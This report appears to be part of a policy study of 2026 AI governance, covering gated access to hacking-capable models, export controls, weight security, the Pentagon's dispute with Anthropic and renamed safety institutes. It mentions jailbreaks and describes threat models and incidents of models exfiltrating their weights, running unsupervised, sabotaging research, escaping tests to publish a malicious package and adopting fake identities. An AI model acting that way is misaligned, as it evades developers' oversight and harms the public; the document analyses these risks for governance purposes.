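A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI took a different approach to the same danger by adding tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which security workers apply and prove who they are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the highest tier unlocked GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on sensitive work. An invitation list like Anthropic's favours organisations the company already knows. An application process gives small, unknown security firms a chance, but impostors can also apply.

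In both programmes the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can watch the work and withdraw access.

### Washington takes a share of the key

At the end of April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed adding about 70 companies to the programme because of security concerns and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that computing power was "not a constraint" and that the company was discussing the additions with the government. Five weeks later Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, after what it called close collaboration with the government and others.

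On the same day, 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, in charge of deciding, through a classified test, which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the government helps choose those partners. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

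Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to much the same effect. Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5 to everybody. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. On 12 June the government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model. Under American export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company switched off both models for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

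The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon had raised the problem, and the administration said Anthropic had not taken it seriously. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the same standard would stop every new release in the industry. An outsider can't easily tell who is right, because the government's letter gave no details of its concern and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem.

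The order had some odd results. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview because the order applied to the newer models. The public lost access to Fable, the version with the most safeguards. The order also treated insiders differently by citizenship, so a foreign engineer at Anthropic lost access, while an American engineer who meant harm would only have been inconvenienced by the general shutdown.

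On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American institutions. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, on the condition that Anthropic look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The same day, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. In under three months, the government had gained a veto over Anthropic's choice of users.

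### Allies in the queue

Britain got the best access among the allies. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, was among the early testers, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reports that Indian payment companies were asking for access within ten days of the April announcement. The June expansion brought in the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, according to Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the expansion also included NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

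ENISA was still negotiating its terms at that point, and the American order then cut it off. It began testing Mythos 5 only in September, five months after the original announcement. OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes considerable pressure in the intervening months, including a letter from 30 members of the European Parliament and new powers under the EU's AI Act, which became enforceable in August. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, by the time ENISA gained access, but the agency's access did not include it.

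The government had some specific reasons for caution. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that the model had gone to partners too closely linked to China, apparently a South Korean telecommunications company. But the June order did not single out that company. It also affected governments that nobody had accused of anything, and the first users to regain access were all American.

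Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands, among others, called for more control over models they now considered critical infrastructure. Their countries have few alternatives, since the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited in Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

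Keeping a defensive tool from an ally can make both countries less safe. A European hospital that waits for a tool to find its security flaws stays exposed the whole time, and criminals who break into it may go on to attack American systems. An Italian air base in 1962, by contrast, lost nothing in peacetime by waiting for an American code to unlock a nuclear bomb, because nobody needed to use it.

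### Where access stands now

By December 2026 the programmes had moved from invitations towards applications. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into one called Specialized Access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's newest restricted model is open to vetted security teams and life scientists, while the public can use Fable 5.2, the same model with its safeguards on. By default the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse.

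OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has at least two levels, Blue and Red. According to OpenAI, the standard safeguards on its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, still apply to Blue users, and only users approved for Red can get fewer refusals. Even with approval, somebody has to turn the setting on for the request. Both companies' programmes have mostly shifted from restricting who may use the model to restricting who may use it with fewer safeguards.

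Less is known about the government's part because in August officials showed their framework for reviewing models to only a handful of companies and did not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry did not know the framework's thresholds, which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

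### Finding flaws and fixing them

Restricted access helps defenders only if they repair the flaws the model finds. By June, Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that checking, reporting and patching them was now the slow part.

The security firm VulnCheck measured how slowly the flaws found by Anthropic's AI are being fixed. It reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws, and *Infosecurity Magazine* reported the results in November 2026 under the title *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 percent. If the 217 repairs took the seven months since the April launch, clearing the rest at the same pace would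 take about 13 years. The backlog is large, although the pace will surely change and the ledger may miss repairs that companies made privately to their own code.

Users have patched flaws faster with Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product that ran on a model open to everyone. They fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks, according to Greg Otto of the news site CyberScoop. This was probably faster because a company can patch its own code the same day, whereas a volunteer who maintains a free program in the evenings first has to work out whether the report is right. So the shortage of maintainers' time matters more to the backlog than who may use Mythos. Anthropic has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, far less than the $100 million of free use for finding flaws.

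Secrecy also slowed things. The original terms limited what partners could tell others about their findings, apparently because the details might have made the partners targets. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic in May that no contract should keep a company from warning others about urgent dangers. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the terms to let partners share key information outside the programme.

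In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also described building Mythos into security products that defenders already use. A small utility could then benefit without having to pass vetting itself.

### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction on a closed model works only until somebody publishes the weights of a comparable one. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones in hacking ability by 6-7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

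Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the usual gap of six to seven months held, the head start on that model ended between 7 October and 7 November, before VulnCheck published its count. The gap may have been longer for Mythos, because it was an unusually large jump and rivals cannot easily train on the answers of a model they cannot use. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

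Restricting each new model in turn means defenders always have a somewhat better tool than attackers who rely on public weights. But a flaw that Mythos Preview found in April stays open until someone repairs it, and an attacker needs only an equally good model to find it. A six-month lead is useful if defenders use it to patch flaws, but so far they have used it mostly to find them.

If only one company holds back its model, the delay may be even shorter than that, because a competitor can release its own closed model sooner. A government rule covering every American developer would address this better, which is a fair argument for involving the US government, but it would not bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights.

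### Protecting weights from thieves and staff

Every restriction on who can use a model also depends on nobody stealing its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal them and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and a few days |
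| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | $10,000 and some weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million and some months |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion and several years |

The third level includes insiders, but a state can also bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own agent hired, so the higher levels have to deal with insiders with professional help. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom American prosecutors charged in 2024 with stealing designs for AI hardware and software, allegedly used much simpler methods. According to the indictment, he pasted material into a notes application, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China.

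The RAND report recommends keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people who can reach them, and building interfaces that let staff use a model without copying it. It also recommends requiring two people for sensitive actions, as missile launch centres do. When the report appeared, developers could not yet reach its fifth security level, and according to the report they would need help from national security agencies to do so. NSPM-11's planned partnerships between intelligence officials and AI companies are a step towards providing that help.

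Developers' public commitments have mostly aimed lower, and no leading developer appears to have claimed RAND's fifth security level. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security for its then-strongest model, with more than 100 controls. It claimed protection against most attackers, but not against the most sophisticated state operations or employees who already had, or could request, lasting access to the systems that handle weights. Google's safety framework of the same year recommended RAND's second level for several dangerous capabilities and the fourth for a model that could fully automate AI research.

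A security agency can fully support securing model weights, since the theft it worries about is Chinese. Unlike most measures pitched as ways to control other actors, weight security also restricts the American company that adopts it. Its researchers lose convenient access to the weights, and their experiments take longer.

### When the model is the insider

Weight security also hinders a misaligned model that tries to copy its own weights to outside computers. Such a model might have as much access as a trusted employee, because companies now use models to write code and operate their systems.

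Upload limits are the clearest example of a defence against both thieves and models. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research proposed them in *Preventing Model Exfiltration with Upload Limits* (2024). Suppose a model has a trillion weights at one byte each, which makes a file of 1,000 gigabytes. If the data centre lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, then

1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days.

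The guards have more than three months to notice the theft, whether a spy or the model itself is sending the data. Compressing the data would shorten that time, and a company with many customers has to let a lot of text out, but the limit on outgoing data doesn't depend on guessing what the thief intends.

Other dangers don't require anyone to steal the weights. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, pointed out in *AI Catastrophes and Rogue Deployments* (2024) that a model could start running without supervision inside the developer's own data centre, without its weights ever crossing the guarded boundary. The model could also sabotage the research it was helping with, or put a hidden weakness into the security software it was writing.

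In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during tests that staff had set up wrongly, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python code. Limiting access to approved customers and securing the weights would not have prevented this harm, because the developer was the user and the weights stayed where they were. Isolating the tests properly, an ordinary accident-safety measure, would have helped.

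### Narrow access and the concentration of power

Limiting control of a powerful system to a few people reduces the number who can steal or misuse it, but also the number who can stop its controllers from misusing it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, examine that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone seizing power by force has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do their work, that check disappears. The plotters might be a head of government, military officers or the executives of an AI company.

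The Forethought paper describes three routes to a coup. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that obey them personally, for instance in the armed forces. An insider could train a secret loyalty into a model that others then adopt, and that loyalty would pass from one generation to the next if models help to build their successors. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities useful for taking power, such as planning, weapons design and hacking. Mythos is nowhere near enough for a coup, but its early distribution is a small example of exclusive access, because one company and then one department decided who could use an exceptional hacking tool.

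Some of Forethought's remedies would reduce secrecy. It recommends that developers publish what their models can do and the rules the models follow, and that those rules forbid helping with a coup, including in government contracts. It also wants independent teams to examine models and training data for hidden loyalties. Security should hold even against the company's own senior executives, whom RAND's table of outside attackers and staff who steal doesn't single out. Forethought also recommends giving several independent institutions access to the strongest models, so that no single group has exclusive access.

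One objection is that every additional user is another possible source of leaks. Forethought's proposal partly answers this, since letting a legislature and the courts use a model on guarded servers is much safer than publishing its weights, but it still leaves more accounts to protect. The details can also be awkward. ENISA's negotiations, for example, covered how much access Anthropic would get to European systems when European bodies used its model.

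Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for moving the most advanced AI work into a government project. He thought private start-ups could not keep weights from Chinese spies, and that such power would be safer under a tested chain of command, answerable to voters and courts, than under a company's board. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a Forethought essay from later that year, argued that merging the developers would remove rivals who can expose and restrain each other, and that the gain in security was uncertain because a single project would be a more tempting target. Aschenbrenner is probably right about private companies' security, but his case assumes that courts and legislators can see what the project is doing, and classification makes that harder.

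The framework of August 2026 has the same weakness. Classifying the NSA's hacking tests makes sense, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to look harmless on them. That reasoning doesn't obviously apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, and smaller companies' business may depend on those criteria. Anthropic said in June that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. In the April announcement, it had suggested that an independent body might eventually run work of this kind.

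Congress could also supervise in private. In 1962 Holifield's committee questioned General Lemnitzer in closed session about nuclear custody, and its members could conclude that the custody arrangement evaded the law. A similar committee could see the list of trusted partners and ask why a company or an ally was missing from it, without publishing any tests.

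## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use

Forethought wanted AI developers' rules to apply even when a government is the customer. Anthropic already had two such rules for the American military, which could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. These rules restricted the security agency itself, and in February 2026 the Defense Department insisted that Anthropic drop both. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut it off from all federal business.

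### A limit with no lock

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. It also received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both limits were in force.

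The military's terms were looser than an ordinary customer's and allowed work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two prohibitions that remained were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can interrupt a harmful request, while Claude Gov only scores requests for risk. Anthropic can't see those scores or the military's requests, and it can't alter or switch off a model once it is running on military systems.

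Anthropic would therefore have to learn of a breach from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He said this use would not have broken either limit. In Lewis and Tertrais's terms, Anthropic's contract denied the military the authority to cross the limits but did not remove its ability to do so.

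### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. In a strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand by telling officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. He also ranked speed above the risks of "imperfect alignment".

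Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

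Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

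### What the designation does

A supply chain risk designation lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Congress created the power in 2010 because it feared someone might slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. Hegseth relied on that law and a similar one from 2018, which has a different route of appeal.

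| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Under the 2010 law, the exclusion covers "national security systems", such as those for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. A contractor can't build Claude into a targeting system but can still use it for its own accounting. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic.

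Even so, his announcement led more than a hundred business customers to contact Anthropic, worried about their association with the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. It had argued from the first day that the designation could not legally apply so broadly, but a contractor that depends on the Pentagon may not want to risk a legal dispute with it.

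On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved elsewhere. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described plans to finish the move within weeks. In early October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

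However, the government did not consistently treat Anthropic as a danger. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying the company's Mythos model around April, according to news reports that the district court cites.

### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful in August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to answer the accusations beforehand.

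She also found that the 2010 law did not apply to Anthropic, because it concerns covert sabotage and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but by August the government no longer defended that claim. Hegseth was also supposed to consider less drastic measures and tell Congress why they would not work, but Lin found only boilerplate. She did not require the department to use Claude, and said it was free to choose another vendor.

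Lin thought the government's conduct contradicted its fears, since Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defence only days before calling it a threat. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because a military can need a supplier it distrusts, which would be a good reason to worry. But that wouldn't explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

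The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, refusing in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military purchasing during a war. In September, the judges upheld the designation two to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing authorised work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

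The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the 2018 law doesn't require an adversary to be involved. They do differ over evidence, since Lin wanted a concrete reason to suspect sabotage, while the majority in Washington accepted a reasonable fear of it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the department can keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors'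 military work, though civilian agencies may still use it.

### The department's argument

The department's best argument is that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that limit the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

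The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. On this view, the public would lose nothing if the two limits were removed, but keeping them would let a company interpret words like "mass" and "autonomous", possibly during a war. A commander facing a hundred incoming drones, for example, couldn't wait for a supplier's opinion on whether an automatic defence counts as autonomous warfare.

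As an example of what worried him, Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said its two limits concerned broad areas of use. But if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, offering exceptions would have involved the company in such decisions, even if it only meant to be flexible.

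Anthropic might also add to its current two limits. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The military will want new models every few months, and a developer could build new preferences into each one. The department tests models before it deploys them, but testing can't rule out every hidden tendency. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing.

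But the government conceded in California that Claude's opacity makes it no riskier than any other company's model. If opacity alone justified exclusion, the department would have to exclude all its AI suppliers. Its remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic in particular.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's two limits rest on different arguments. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mainly that the technology isn't ready. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they needed did not exist yet. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. A supplier can object to a use on these grounds without claiming command of the military.

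The judges' remarks help Anthropic here. Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and a model that unpredictable seems a poor choice for selecting human targets.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold location records, purchases and social media posts for millions of people. In the past, most of them were protected because the agency had far too few analysts to study them all. A model could compile a profile of every one of them without any single step breaking the law. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would then protect them very little, and Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal would depend on what the law counts as surveillance.

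This is a strong argument for changing the law, but a weaker one for letting a company fill the gap. Anthropic can reply that it was only declining to sell something, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A refusal is an inconvenience if the military has several good suppliers, but it amounts to a veto if one model is far ahead or every leading developer refuses the same use. The department needed more than six months to move its classified work off Claude, so its fear of dependence had some basis. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have gone to the other extreme by taking away the supplier's right to refuse.

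Neither court decided whether the two limits were wise.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI accepts use "for all lawful purposes" but lists three red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. The first two are very close to the limits Anthropic refused to drop.

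The difference is in the wording and the enforcement. OpenAI's contract permits lawful uses consistent with "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The department sets its own operational requirements and writes many of the protocols, so it could loosen some of these conditions. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that the phrase about lawful use left "plenty of wiggle room". If the department's lawyers approved a use that OpenAI considered mass surveillance, each side could claim that the agreement supported its position.

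OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. The department can reach its models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers it can update. OpenAI does not put models on devices such as drones. It criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies, which fairly describes Anthropic's position with Claude Gov.

However, a classifier cannot catch a prohibited use it does not recognise, and a request to match names across two lists looks much the same whether it comes from a payroll office or a surveillance programme. If Claude or ChatGPT recommends a target, the supplier may not be able to tell whether an officer reviews the recommendation before anyone fires.

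The department therefore broke with Anthropic, which could not interfere with a deployed model, and signed with OpenAI, which says it runs safety software on every request. So a supplier's technical control can't have been the department's only objection. It may have cared more about a contract that gave the final say to the law and the department. But if OpenAI's classifiers ever blocked something the military needed, that would conflict with NSPM-11, the June order that bars suppliers from disabling or degrading systems American personnel depend on.

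Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil. The department later added ChatGPT and then Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. Hegseth's January memorandum applies to all AI contracts, so Google and xAI presumably face the same "any lawful use" clause. A supplier that accepts the clause without further conditions has no additional limits to enforce, so any check on the military's conduct must come from the department's own lawyers and inspectors, Congress and the courts.

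### Whose limits the department will accept

The Joint Chiefs resisted locks on American weapons in 1962 for a similar reason, since a missing code might leave their troops "disarmed in effect". Both customers objected to losing readiness or discretion. But Kennedy commanded the Chiefs and could order the locks over their objections, and a congressional committee was pressing for locks on allied weapons. Anthropic had only a contract with the Pentagon, which could end it and buy elsewhere. Anthropic also lacked the democratic standing that made Kennedy's order legitimate.

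The department has accepted some limits on itself. It used Claude under both of Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and Anthropic heard only praise for the model's performance. The department's own directive on autonomous weapons also requires human judgement over the use of force, though the department can rewrite it.

Publicity may have mattered as much as the limits. Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" through the press, and Lin concluded that officials would probably have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public. If so, a supplier that said less in public might have kept similar terms. OpenAI's red lines are some evidence for this, but the government's lawyers maintained that the government would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately.

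Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so not everyone with long experience of the armed forces shared Hegseth's view, though these former officials no longer had to run the department. The dispute also involved a single administration that already disliked Anthropic's politics, and it came to a head just as the war with Iran began. A different secretary might have let the contract lapse and bought another model.

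Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to national security despite the company's support for restrictions on China. He did so five months after it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies.

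## Safety institutes recast as security bodies, and the debate over securitization

A year before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the British and American governments began removing the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June, the United States turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies dated from late 2023, so comparing their work before and after these changes is a fair way to test whether a security framing affects which risks get attention.

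### Britain drops bias and keeps misalignment

The British government launched its institute in November 2023 with a promise to examine every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The institute grew out of a task force with £100 million of initial funding, so it had substantial funding before its name included "security".

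Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* lists the institute's partners, including the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and mentions a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

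The government also announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, Fortune (2025) reported. Kyle said the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. His claim is hard to reconcile with dropping bias, which the government itself had used as an example in 2023.

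Misalignment stayed within the institute's remit. Kyle told MPs that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December reported that models' success rate on simplified tests of the skills needed to copy themselves had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), a 2026 report from the institute described an Anthropic model taking on "multiple fake identities".

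Some work on social harms also continued. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities published a study in *Science* that tested how well 19 models could change the political opinions of nearly 77,000 British people.

The institute's work changed less than its name did, and the clearest loss was its work on bias. The shift to security may not be the main reason for that loss. Kyle spoke three days after Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that governments should worry less about AI's risks, and Fortune described Kyle's remarks as very similar in tone. A British minister who wanted good relations with Washington had a motive to drop a subject that the new administration disliked.

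### The American centre and its Chinese subjects

The American institute had less money, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. That year it and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published the results. In March 2025, before the renaming, *Wired* reported that the institute's outside research partners had received new instructions, which removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias".

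Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then told the renamed centre to evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to investigate malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). His examples did not include loss of control. CIO Dive quotes Lutnick's complaint that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", though most of the work he assigned to the centre concerned national security.

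Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift in focus from long-term risk towards speed and global competitiveness.

The centre's publications support both of them. It continued to test American models, and in September 2025 it described helping OpenAI and Anthropic fix security flaws. The same month it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The centre also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, a measurement the Trump administration had asked for in its AI Action Plan.

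These results are useful, and weak safeguards matter wherever the model comes from. But the centre publicly listed the Chinese developer's failings, while it helped the American developers in private and gave a friendly account of that help. The security framing seems to have affected whose failures the centre publicised more than which tests it ran.

By mid-2026 Congress was considering giving the centre a security title as well. Text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". A rival draft kept the existing name, but its summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as a subject for voluntary standards on AI security. Safety researchers value interpretability largely as a way to detect misalignment, so the term "security" was coming to include work once called "safety".

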